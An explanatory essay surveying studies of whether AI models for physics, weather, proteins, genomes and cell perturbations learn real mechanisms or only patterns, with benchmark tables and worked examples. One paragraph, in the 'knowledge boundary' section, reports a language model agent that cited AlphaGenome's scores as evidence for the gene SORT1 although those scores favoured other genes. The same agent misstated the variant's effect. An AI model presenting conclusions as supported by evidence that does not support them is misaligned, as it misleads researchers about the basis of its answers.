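Infants look longer at an object that seems to pass through a wall than at one that stops. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea for machines in *IntPhys 2*. They made groups of matching videos in which objects behaved normally or did something impossible, such as vanishing while out of view or passing through a solid obstacle. For models that predict video, they used prediction error as a measure of surprise, which should be larger for the impossible version. They asked language models that accept video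 whether the events were plausible. Guessing would score 50%.

| System | IntPhys (older, simple scenes) | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, predicts embeddings | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2, predicts embeddings | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, predicts compressed video | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2, predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, language model | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

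The older test is good evidence for LeCun's approach, though Cosmos, which doesn't use it, did nearly as well as V-JEPA 2. The advantage almost disappears on the newer test, which has more realistic scenes, some camera movement and objects that stay hidden for longer. Because the video predictors process only a few dozen frames at a time, they may fail because they lose track of a hidden object, rather than because they predict that it will break a physical law. But object permanence is one of the things the test measures. The machine scores also overstate performance, since Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from several settings.

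Defenders of language models can point out that V-JEPA 2 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by only two points, and that critics have underestimated language models before, since later models came much closer than GPT-3.5 to people's sensory ratings of words. *Apple-π* reports that models that combine video generation with stronger understanding modules outperformed plain video models, although both did worse on real footage than on simulations.

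LeCun's view is compatible with much of this progress, because he already accepts that language models are good with symbols. The disagreement is about whether more training of the same kind will teach them to track a ball behind a wall. In the 2025 IntPhys 2 results, neither approach came close to human performance, even on things infants begin to grasp. Newer language models may do better.

### Cyclones missing from the training data

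Weather is a harder and more useful test than rolling balls. Conventional forecasts simulate the atmosphere with physical equations. A learned weather model instead trains on decades of records to predict the state of the whole atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. These models run at least 10,000 times faster than conventional ones, and the best are more accurate on many measures for forecasts up to ten days ahead.

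*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this skill extends to storms stronger than any in the training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but missing from the record. To create some, the researchers removed from the records for 1979 to 2015 every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Cyclones with lower central pressure are stronger, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. The researchers then trained the model FourCastNet on the remaining data and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

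The model failed to forecast their strength. Its predicted pressures barely went below 980. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in training, the model predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all its forecasts showed a much weaker storm, while nearly all the forecasts from a model trained on the full records reached Category 5. This resembles the result for slow balls in Kang and colleagues' experiment, where the model also shifted an unfamiliar case towards the range in its training data.

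A smaller training set doesn't explain the failure. The researchers also trained a model on records from which they had removed the same number of moments at random, while keeping the strong storms, and it did about as well as the model trained on the full records. Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the model trained without strong cyclones was just as good at forecasting everyday weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms.

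FourCastNet did better when strong cyclones were removed from the training data for only one region. Two further models were trained, one without strong cyclones in the western Pacific and the other without those in the North Atlantic. Each could predict many Category 5 storms in the region where it had trained on none, though usually less well than the full model. So FourCastNet had not simply memorised what happens in each place, and could apply what it learned from cyclones in one region to those in another. But strong storms outside the tropics didn't help it predict strong tropical cyclones. The training data included plenty of these storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but they get their energy in a different way and have a different relation between wind and pressure.

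Sun and colleagues also checked a law directly. In a mature cyclone, away from the surface, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances the outward effects of the circling wind and the Earth's rotation:

g × slope = V²/r + fV

Here V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, f depends on latitude, and the slope is how steeply a surface of equal pressure rises away from the centre. At 20 degrees north and 50 kilometres from the centre, the surface should rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre if the wind is 50 metres per second, but by only 3.5 if the wind is 40. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts did not keep this balance, even when the model had been trained on all the storms and forecast them fairly well. A model can therefore be useful without obeying the law, and breaking the law can't be the whole reason the other model failed.

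Newer models have improved on some of this. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned models with the leading physics-based system, run by the European weather centre ECMWF. The best learned model, FGN, gave better position forecasts for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. It still tended to underestimate peak winds, for which the physics-based system stayed closer to the reference data. Position is in some ways easier to forecast than peak wind, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. Rare paths can be harder to forecast. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that an earlier learned model, Pangu-Weather, beat physics-based models on tracks overall but not on sudden turns.

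FGN and another learned model, GenCast, also reproduced how wind and pressure vary together in cyclones, once Chalumeau and colleagues had corrected for errors in each quantity separately. FGN did so even though its training scored each quantity at each place separately and never directly rewarded getting the relationship right. Sun and colleagues mention related work in which learned weather models responded realistically to small disturbances unlike anything in their training data. These results make it hard to argue that the models only match patterns. But nobody had removed strong cyclones from FGN's training data, so its success in 2025 doesn't show that it could forecast a storm stronger than any in that data.

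## What protein and genome models learn about molecules

Protein models learn mostly from sequences that survived evolution, along with a smaller number of measured shapes. This is because biologists have no records of proteins folding comparable to the records of the moving atmosphere used to train weather models. A protein model might learn the forces that make a protein fold, or only the patterns those forces have left in the surviving sequences.

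A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Some attract water, others repel it, and some carry an electric charge. These differences make the chain fold into a particular shape, and much of what a protein can do depends on that shape.

### Filling in hidden amino acids

ESM-2, a widely used protein language model, treats each amino acid as a token. During training, developers hide about 15% of the positions in a sequence, according to *Bingo*, and the network gives each of the 20 amino acids a probability at every hidden position. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct amino acid, as it is for words in a text model. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* estimates that ESM-2 was trained on about 65 million distinct sequences.

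These data don't describe a protein's shape or what it does, but they carry traces of both, because a gene tends to persist only if its protein folds and works. As *Starting at Go* explains, amino acids that touch in the folded protein vary together as the protein evolves, even if they are far apart along the chain. When a mutation spoils a contact, evolution favours a second mutation that repairs it.

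Suppose that positions 10 and 50 of a protein touch, and that we have its sequence from 100 species. Each position holds either lysine, which has a positive charge, or glutamate, which has a negative one. Opposite charges attract, so the pairs that hold the protein together are more common. These counts are invented:

| | Glutamate at 50 | Lysine at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lysine at 10 | 45 | 5 |
| Glutamate at 10 | 5 | 45 |

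If a model ignores position 10, the best it can do at position 50 is to give each amino acid a probability of one half, for an average penalty of 0.69. If it uses position 10, it can give the more common partner a probability of 0.9:

average penalty = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33

Training rewards the model for connecting the two positions. If they varied independently, each cell would contain about 25 sequences, and knowing position 10 would not help the model predict the other position.

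The model's predictions would improve just as much if we replaced the two amino acids with meaningless symbols, so it doesn't need to represent charge. The same table could arise without any contact between the two positions. If half the species inherited lysine and glutamate from one ancestor, and the other half inherited the reverse from another, the positions would vary together through descent alone. Ancestry would then mislead us in the same way as lush growth did in the garden example.

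### What the models recover without labels

*AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that protein models' embeddings group amino acids by charge and by whether they avoid water, although nobody gave the models these properties. The models also learn which amino acids touch in the folded protein. ESMFold, which builds on ESM-2, uses this information to predict a protein's shape from a single sequence.

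A model can also estimate whether a protein will tolerate a mutation:

score = ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid)

In the example, if position 10 holds lysine, changing position 50 from glutamate to lysine scores ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. If position 10 holds glutamate, the same change scores +2.2. Cai and colleagues report that scores from models trained without labels correlate consistently but only moderately with laboratory measurements of more than 200 sets of mutations. Larger models don't consistently do better. The probabilities also partly reflect how often biologists have sequenced related species, which has nothing to do with how well a protein works.

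Designing a protein is a harder test. ProGen, a model that generates sequences one amino acid at a time, produced artificial versions of lysozyme, an enzyme that attacks bacteria. Some of them showed measurable activity in the laboratory.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find out what the embeddings contain. An embedding may have a thousand numbers, each mixing several properties. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the embedding into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the embedding from that list. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and the use of many features at once, which encourages each feature to correspond to one recurring property. Researchers then look for what the proteins that activate a feature have in common. In protein models they have found features for active sites, where an enzyme's reaction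 takes place, and for disulfide bonds, which link two parts of a chain. As with probes, finding a feature doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Physics or evolutionary statistics

A model that had learned the physics of folding should detect when a protein can no longer hold its shape. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) tested this with shortened proteins that cells can produce by leaving out part of a gene's message. One short version of human myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two of the protein's helices. Without them, water-avoiding amino acids would be exposed, so the rest of the protein probably can't keep its usual shape.

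The language-model systems ESMFold and OmegaFold, as well as AlphaFold 2, predicted that a shortened protein would keep nearly the same shape as the matching part of the whole protein. The difference was about one ångström or less, which is shorter than most bonds between atoms. The same tendency appeared across 18 shortened proteins.

To investigate how ESM-2 predicts contacts, they then changed each amino acid in a sequence to every alternative and recorded how the model's probabilities shifted at all other positions. The pairs of positions that affected each other most were usually in contact. On 1,431 proteins, this method identified contacts with an average precision of 0.80, against 0.67 for a standard statistical method that analyses related sequences directly.

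In another experiment, the researchers hid all of a protein except two touching segments of 11 amino acids each, then gradually revealed more of it. ESM-2 recovered half of the contacts once about 16 neighbours were visible on each side of the segments, and revealing neighbours worked about three times as well as revealing positions at random. In one protein, two touching helices lie almost 200 positions apart in the sequence. ESM-2 didn't predict their contact with 13 neighbours visible on each side, but predicted it completely with 14.

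A calculation of physical forces would be unlikely to jump like this, but a system that looks up a stored pattern might well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores statistics about pairs of short motifs that tend to touch. These motifs may recur in different protein families, so the model has learned something more general than a list of known proteins, though it hasn't learned physics.

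AlphaFold is a harder case because it was trained on measured protein structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* presented AlphaFold 2 as the first computational method to regularly reach atomic accuracy even when no similar structure was known. The system normally receives an alignment of related sequences, whose patterns can indicate which amino acids are in contact, and it can also receive known structures as templates.

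Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, withheld the related sequences and gave AlphaFold one protein's sequence and a candidate shape, which might be nearly right or badly wrong. They used AlphaFold's confidence to judge how well the two fitted, and repeated this for 133 proteins with thousands of candidate shapes each. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.925 with the candidates' true quality, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function.

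Yet AlphaFold predicted the shapes of these proteins badly from the sequence alone, averaging 0.41 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Roney and Ovchinnikov infer that it has learned something like an energy function, a score that is best near the protein's true shape, but needs the related sequences to find that shape among a vast number of possibilities. They don't claim that the score is a physical energy.

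Other results suggest that this function has a limited range. Some proteins can switch between two folds, and *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) cites several groups who found that AlphaFold could predict the second fold only if it had learned that fold in training. AlphaFold 2 also largely fails to predict the damage from single mutations that destabilise a protein. These failures are compatible with the result of Roney and Ovchinnikov, who tested whether AlphaFold could rank many shapes for one natural sequence. A score can do this well and still barely change when the sequence changes.

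### Altering the pocket and the molecule

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict a protein's shape together with the position of a small molecule, or ligand, bound to it. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within two ångströms of their true position without being given the pocket's location.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such predictions depend on the forces that hold a ligand in place. They began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, which supplies energy for much of what cells do. Positively charged amino acids in the protein's binding pocket help hold ATP's negatively charged tail.

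The researchers made three versions of the protein by altering the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP: isoleucine 10, threonine 14, valine 18, alanine 31, lysine 33, aspartate 86, lysine 129, glutamine 131, asparagine 132, leucine 134 and aspartate 145. In the first, all 11 became glycine, which has almost no side chain. In the second, all became phenylalanine, whose bulky rings avoid water and would fill the pocket. In the third, each became an amino acid very different in size and polarity. The lysines became glycine, isoleucine, valine and leucine became aspartate, and the other six became tryptophan, the largest amino acid.

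The researchers also simulated physical forces to estimate how often ATP would remain bound. They compared the results with those of four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

| Pocket | ATP bound in simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | All four found the right position, with errors from 0.2 to 2.2 ångströms |
| All glycine | 42% | All four kept ATP in much the same position |
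| All phenylalanine | 0% | Some moved ATP, but stayed biased towards the pocket; RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 kept it entirely inside |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | ATP stayed in the pocket with little change in position |

Masters and colleagues count the glycine result against the models, but their own simulation makes this doubtful. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone, nothing blocks its way, and it stays bound about two thirds as often as before. The other two results are much clearer failures. Several of the predicted structures even had overlapping atoms. Boltz-1 and Chai-1 did respond to some details, stacking part of ATP against one of the new tryptophans, but they still put ATP where it couldn't fit.

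CDK2 was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test with MEK1, which was not. Three of the models again put the ligand in nearly the same place whatever the change to the pocket, while RoseTTAFold never placed it correctly. The researchers also altered the pockets of 285 other complexes. After each kind of alteration, AlphaFold 3 left the ligand in place in more than half of the cases it had got right before.

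Changing the ligand produced more varied results. Glucose binds to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase mainly through hydrogen bonds from its alcohol groups. The researchers capped these groups one at a time with methyl groups, which prevent such bonds and take up space. In the simulation, unaltered glucose was bound 91% of the time, compared with 81% with one methyl group, 6% with two and never with three or more. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold gradually moved the molecule out of the pocket as more groups were capped, though not far. Boltz-1 kept it close to the original site even when every group was capped. Chai-1 moved it out completely after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues treat this as the expected response, but in the simulation, glucose with one methyl group usually stayed bound.

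In a final test, researchers replaced ATP's negative tail with groups carrying one, two or three positive charges. The pocket is also positively charged, so it should repel these groups, and in the simulation none of the altered molecules stayed in ATP's position. Adding one charge had little effect on any model's prediction. With three charges, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 placed part of the molecule outside the pocket, which suggests some sensitivity to charge, while the predictions of RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 hardly changed.

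These models rely heavily on related sequences and known structures. If 11 amino acids out of a few hundred are changed, a database search will probably return the same relatives, so much of the input still describes a protein that binds ATP. This explains the error but doesn't justify it, because the input also includes the altered sequence. The simulations are also imperfect evidence because they use approximate forces, but it doesn't take a precise calculation to see that ATP can't fit in a space occupied by 11 bulky rings.

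### New ligands for real proteins

Chemists need to predict how new molecules bind to real proteins, and they may not care how a model handles a pocket lined with phenylalanine, which evolution is unlikely to produce. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2025) tested models on unpublished structures of 557 ligands bound to Mac1, a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within two ångströms of their measured positions, and Boltz-2 placed 52%. A conventional docking program, which searches for a good fit using approximate physical energies, placed 41%.

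Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between AlphaFold 3's accuracy and a ligand's similarity to those in its training data, which suggests that the model was not only recalling similar ligands. However, the protein was familiar, since up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 molecules were already in public databases. The models also tended to miss changes in the protein. In 20 of the measured structures, a loop swung open by about eight ångströms to accommodate the ligand, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these movements.

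Less familiar proteins are harder to model. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) tested the model Boltz-1x on GPCRs, which are receptors in cell membranes and a major class of drug targets. They used 253 GPCR complexes from families missing from the model's training set. Boltz-1x predicted the core of the receptors well, which is unsurprising because all GPCRs share a similar core and its training data included hundreds of others. But it placed only 114 of the ligands correctly. It put another 55 in the wrong pocket and 84 in roughly the right place but in the wrong position.

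Physics-based docking with Boltz's receptors found the right position for 45 of those 84 among its five best guesses. Some of the team work for Schrödinger, which sells the docking software, and a chemist who didn't know the answer would still have to choose among the five. Even so, the result suggests that the receptor shapes were often accurate enough to determine where the ligand belonged, but that Boltz failed to find that position.

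Zhang and colleagues likewise found that similarity to the training data was a poor guide to which predictions would be right. But when they tried the newer Boltz-2, most of the improvement came from 73 complexes that had been added to its training data. Both studies are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that co-folding models memorise, but familiar examples could still have a large influence. The models can generalise to new ligands, but they don't reliably calculate the forces that determine whether a ligand stays bound.

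### Genomes and genes that cannot work

Genome models apply similar training to DNA, whose four letters are called nucleotides. Evo 2, one of the best known, learned from the genomes of species across all domains of life. To make a protein, a cell needs several stretches of DNA in the right order. A promoter marks where copying begins and a terminator ends it. Between them, a start codon, coding sequence and stop codon specify the protein.

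In *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences*, Jiang, Liu and Wang (2025) built artificial genes that combined these parts from distantly related species. Many of the promoters were random sequences that experiments had shown to work. The researchers then moved one part so that the gene could no longer produce its protein, for example by putting the terminator before the coding sequence. A model passed if, on average, it gave the broken versions a significantly lower probability than the working ones.

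Nine of the 12 models detected fewer than half of the types of rearrangement on at least one of five datasets. Only Evo 2 and GENERanno did consistently well. GENERanno has one-fourteenth as many parameters as the version of Evo 2 tested, and its developers selected training data from active regions of the genome, so the choice of training data may matter more than model size.

All of the models, including Evo 2, were less accurate when they had given the working gene a low probability. The models also tended to miss the rearrangements that broke the most steps, though these should be the easiest to detect for any system that represents how a gene works. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on resemblance to natural DNA rather than on any understanding of mechanism.

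A genome model estimates how likely evolution is to have produced a given sequence. A working artificial gene and a broken one are both extremely unlikely, so giving both a low probability is correct for the task the model was trained on. The result shows that these probabilities are a poor guide to function in unfamiliar DNA, but the network may still contain information about function that another method might find.

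Small natural differences in DNA also cause prediction errors. Cai and colleagues describe tests of Enformer, which predicts gene activity from DNA. It does well across the genome, but when the same gene differs slightly between two people, it often mispredicts whether the difference raises or lowers the gene's activity. They cite a 2026 preprint that reports the same gap for AlphaGenome, a more recent model. When comparing different genes, a model can use anything that tends to accompany high activity, while predicting the effect of one changed letter is closer to predicting the result of an intervention.

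### The knowledge boundary

Cai and colleagues define a model's knowledge boundary as the range of inputs, tasks and conditions over which its outputs are reliable. They trace it to five design choices: the data, the network's architecture, the training objective, how developers evaluate the model, and how people use it afterwards. ESM-2 can't distinguish two DNA variants that produce the same amino acid, because its vocabulary contains only amino acids. AlphaGenome processes a million nucleotides at a time, so it can't take account of DNA outside that stretch.

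BioReason lets a language model rely on a genome model by giving it the embeddings that the genome model produces from a DNA sequence. When judging from the sequence whether a variant causes disease, the language model alone was right 49% of the time. Adding the genome model Evo 2 raised this to 80%, and adding an older one, Nucleotide Transformer, raised it to 61%. When the language model instead received a description of the gene and its pathway in words and had to name the resulting disease, it reached 90% alone, and adding a genome model made little difference.

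The improvement from 49% to 80% may not mean that Evo 2 supplied knowledge about DNA that text doesn't contain. Cai and colleagues report a later test in which BioReason was just as accurate when researchers shuffled its biological inputs. If that holds for the disease variants too, the improvement can't have come from information about the particular sequence. Fine-tuning could have taught the combined system some other way to raise its score.

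An AI system can give a correct answer that does not come from the evidence it cites. A language model agent that could use AlphaGenome had to explain how a DNA variant affects LDL cholesterol. It named the gene SORT1 and cited AlphaGenome's score as evidence. Experiments had established in 2010 that SORT1 is the right gene, but AlphaGenome had given higher scores to two neighbouring genes, CELSR2 and PSRC1. The agent also claimed that the variant reduces SORT1's activity, whereas the experiments show an increase. It may have recalled the gene from the scientific literature and then interpreted AlphaGenome's output to match. Anyone who checked only the gene's name would have credited AlphaGenome.

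### A language model that folds proteins itself

One response to this problem is to have the language model do the biological computation itself. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) adapted Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, to predict protein shapes. A protein model first converts each amino acid into an embedding. The language model then processes the whole protein twice, and a linear map converts its internal states into a predicted shape. The model can use the internal states from the second pass when answering questions about the protein.

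RumiFold predicted protein structures about as accurately as SimpleFold, a dedicated folding model with a similar number of trained parameters (0.840 against 0.832, where 1 is a perfect match). Learning to fold proteins also seemed to help it predict what they do. It scored 0.683 on a standard measure, while a version with the same inputs but no folding training scored 0.638. However, RumiFold became worse at general language, losing 14 to 21 points on four tests.

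The researchers also took 1,448 enzymes that RumiFold had correctly described as catalytic (able to speed up chemical reactions) and replaced the amino acids that carry out the catalysis, along with their immediate neighbours, with alanine. RumiFold no longer described 32% of them as catalytic, compared with 3% when the replacements were elsewhere. The researchers then kept the altered sequence but restored the model's original internal states at the catalytic positions, which brought back 90% of the lost descriptions. As with the edits to Othello-GPT, this is good evidence that the model uses those states.

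This is weaker evidence that RumiFold represents how enzymes work, because the model still described 68% of the enzymes as catalytic after they had lost the amino acids that do the chemistry. Lu and colleagues note that the question was deliberately coarse and that an altered enzyme still has the fold and family of an enzyme. That is a fair explanation, but it also means the answers depended largely on resemblance to other enzymes, much as the co-folding models kept ATP in a pocket that could no longer hold it.

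Their most striking example is TMEM68, a human protein whose function biologists established only in 2023. Lu and colleagues did not train RumiFold on the functions of TMEM68 or most of its close relatives. When asked what TMEM68 does, RumiFold gave more attention to the histidine at position 130 than to any of the other 323 amino acids. Erasing the model's internal state at that position lowered the probability of the answer "catalytic" from 0.85 to 0.65. Experiments had found that mutating this histidine abolishes the enzyme's activity. But as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, a biologist would have picked the same histidine by comparing TMEM68 with related enzymes, so RumiFold could have found it from evolutionary patterns without representing the chemistry.

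## Whether models can predict how a cell responds to a change

A protein model that correctly predicted how a mutation affects an enzyme would still not show how the mutation affects the cell. Changing the activity of one gene can change the activity of hundreds of others. Many researchers now hope to build a "virtual cell", which Infobae's *Qué son las células virtuales y por qué generan optimismo* (2026) describes as a computer model realistic enough to predict how any type of cell will respond to any change.

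### Counting transcripts

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA molecules called transcripts. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the transcripts of each gene in each cell, producing a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that public databases now cover more than 100 million cells. The counts are noisy, and many are zero, because the method misses some of the RNA. A zero can mean that the gene was inactive or that the method missed its few transcripts.

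Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on tens of millions of these cells. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by activity, with some hidden, and learns to predict the hidden genes from the rest. scGPT receives each gene with its activity level and learns to predict hidden levels. Both kinds of training reward a model for learning which genes tend to be active together. Geneformer's developers made the stronger claim that it had "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics".

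Two genes can be active together because one switches on the other, or because a third gene controls both. Biologists can distinguish these cases with CRISPR interference, which largely silences a chosen gene. Silencing gene A will reduce gene B's activity if A activates B, but will leave B much as it was if gene C controls both. Predicting the result therefore directly tests causal knowledge, and the causal hierarchy theorem implies that the result generally can't be inferred from records of undisturbed cells.

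Sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after a change. Biologists instead compare a group of altered cells with a group of unaltered ones. This shows the change's effect on the group but not on any one cell.

### Seven models against simple addition

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep learning models, GEARS and CPA. Their first test used an experiment on K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells, in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained the models further on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then asked them to predict the other 62 pairs. They repeated this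 with five random splits and measured

error = √[Σ (predicted activity − observed activity)²]

over the 1,000 most active genes.

One baseline always predicted no change from unaltered cells. The other added the two separate effects:

prediction for A and B together = activity with A + activity with B − activity in unaltered cells

The activities are on a log scale, so adding two changes multiplies their effects. If raising A doubles a gene's activity and raising B triples it, the additive baseline predicts that raising both will increase it sixfold.

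Here is an invented example with three measured genes:

| | Unaltered | A raised | B raised | Additive prediction | Observed with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Gene 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gene 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The additive prediction is exact for gene 1. Gene 2 rises less than predicted, which biologists call a buffering interaction, perhaps because A and B act through the same pathway and either alone has nearly the full effect. Gene 3 rises more than predicted, which is a synergistic interaction and might happen if its activation requires both A and B. The additive baseline's error is √(0² + 0.9² + 1.5²), or about 1.7, compared with 3.1 for predicting no change.

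In the real experiment, all seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, which used none of the data on pairs. Addition is a strong baseline because interactions are uncommon. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. A model can beat addition only by predicting some of these interactions without making larger errors elsewhere.

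They therefore also tested whether the models could identify the interactions. None did better than the no-change baseline, which in effect predicts buffering wherever the additive baseline predicts a large effect. The deep models also mostly predicted buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and those predictions were seldom correct. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT each made the same prediction regardless of which genes had been altered.

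In a second test, the models had to predict the effect of silencing a gene that nobody had altered in the training data. This is where a foundation model's knowledge of how genes are related should help most. The linear baseline was

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Y contains the activity of every measured gene after every change. G gives each measured gene a short list of numbers, P does the same for each altered gene, and W determines how the two lists combine. b is each measured gene's average activity across the changes in the training data. For example, if each list had only one number, with G = 2, W = 0.8, P = 0.5 and b = 3, the predicted activity would be 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 3 = 3.8.

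An even simpler baseline used only b, so it made the same prediction whichever gene was silenced. Across three datasets from K562 cells and retinal RPE1 cells, no deep model consistently beat either baseline. The comparison excluded scFoundation and CPA, which were unsuited to this test.

The researchers had invited the models' developers to check their code, so careless use of the models probably doesn't explain the results. But the researchers used only four datasets, mainly from cancer cells, which Geneformer's developers had deliberately left out of its training data.

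### Why an average is hard to beat

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, got a similar result at the drug company Pfizer. They measured the correlation between the predicted and observed changes from unaltered cells. Across three datasets, predicting the average of the altered training cells scored 0.10 higher than scGPT and 0.07 higher than GEARS. On the 20 genes that changed most, the differences were not significant. They then improved the average with prior knowledge of the experiment, setting a gene's predicted activity to zero if the experiment silenced it and doubling it if the experiment activated it. They also found that a widely used version of one dataset labelled some altered cells as unaltered, which could have distorted earlier comparisons.

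The average does well because cells with different altered genes often resemble one another. But it can't distinguish the effects of any two genes, so it wouldn't help a drug developer choose which of two to target. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each prediction matched its own experiment better than the other predictions did, the average scored no better than chance.

Critics of these benchmarks therefore have reason to object to the measures. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) found that changing the measure can reverse the ranking of models that predict responses to unfamiliar drugs. It cites another study whose title claims that deep models "do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics".

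*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent comparisons, supports both sides to some extent. It tested 13 methods on 25 datasets using 24 measures. For unfamiliar single-gene changes, predicted and observed gene activity had a correlation above 0.95 in most datasets, but most genes barely change, so a model can score well by nearly copying the unaltered cells. Identifying the genes that changed most was much harder. The deep learning model PerturbNet found 56% of them on average, while most other methods failed to find them reliably in several datasets. But when two genes were changed and the training data included at least one of those changes, simple additive and linear baselines often still predicted overall activity better than complex models.

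So deep learning can beat simple baselines, as PerturbNet did on a measure that biologists care about. But PerturbNet's advantage didn't come from training on a huge atlas of undisturbed cells, and the two foundation models in the comparison, scGPT and scFoundation, tended to predict responses that varied too little.

### Whether attention shows which genes control which

A foundation model might predict badly and still contain a useful map of gene regulation. Some researchers have tried to extract this map from the model's attention heads, which pass information between tokens. If the token for gene B draws heavily on the token for gene A, perhaps A regulates B.

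In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this on scGPT and Geneformer. In the main test, he used Geneformer's attention to predict which genes would change when biologists silenced a given gene in K562 cells. His score was the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Attention scored 0.704, and simply measuring how strongly two genes' activities correlate scored 0.703.

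Ranking genes by how much their activity normally varies scored 0.881, even though this ranking is the same whichever gene is silenced. Some genes respond to almost anything, and knowing which ones do is more useful here than estimating which genes regulate which. Combining three such simple statistics gave 0.895, and adding attention to them didn't help.

Attention and correlation didn't always perform equally well. In RPE1 cells, attention clearly did better than correlation (0.748 against 0.658), though normal variation did better than both (0.866). In an experiment that activated genes instead of silencing them, attention did worse than correlation. The title of the version later published in *BMC Genomics*, which *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) lists among its references, is more cautious. It says only that attention adds nothing to gene-level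 features in predicting which genes respond, which seems the better summary.

Kendiukhov also switched off the 50 attention heads that best matched known regulation and found no significant drop in the score, whereas switching off 20 random heads lowered it slightly. He concludes that the "regulatory" heads aren't causally important for the prediction. But the baseline score matches the one he got from attention in layer 13 of 18, and the signs of regulation were strongest in the late layers. If he read the score from layer 13, switching off heads in that layer or later could not have affected it, while many of the random heads would have been in earlier layers, where they could. His comparison with simple statistics doesn't have this problem and is stronger evidence.

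### Learning from experiments on other cells

Newer models train on data from altered cells as well as undisturbed ones. The non-profit Arc Institute trained its State model on data from nearly 170 million undisturbed cells and more than 100 million altered ones, according to Myllia Biotechnology's *A Landmark STATE Model Publication in Cell*. State was reportedly 50% better than earlier methods at distinguishing the effects of different changes, and twice as accurate at identifying which genes responded. Myllia sells such data, so it has an interest in the claim that models need more of it.

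Arc also runs the Virtual Cell Challenge, an annual public competition. In 2025, teams had to predict the effects of silencing genes in human embryonic stem cells. Of the 300 silenced genes, 150 were for training, 50 for a public test and 100 for the final test, according to *PRiMeFlow* (2026). Three measures determined the score: the error in each gene's predicted activity, whether the model identified the genes that responded, and whether each predicted effect was closer to the true effect of silencing that gene than to the effects of silencing others.

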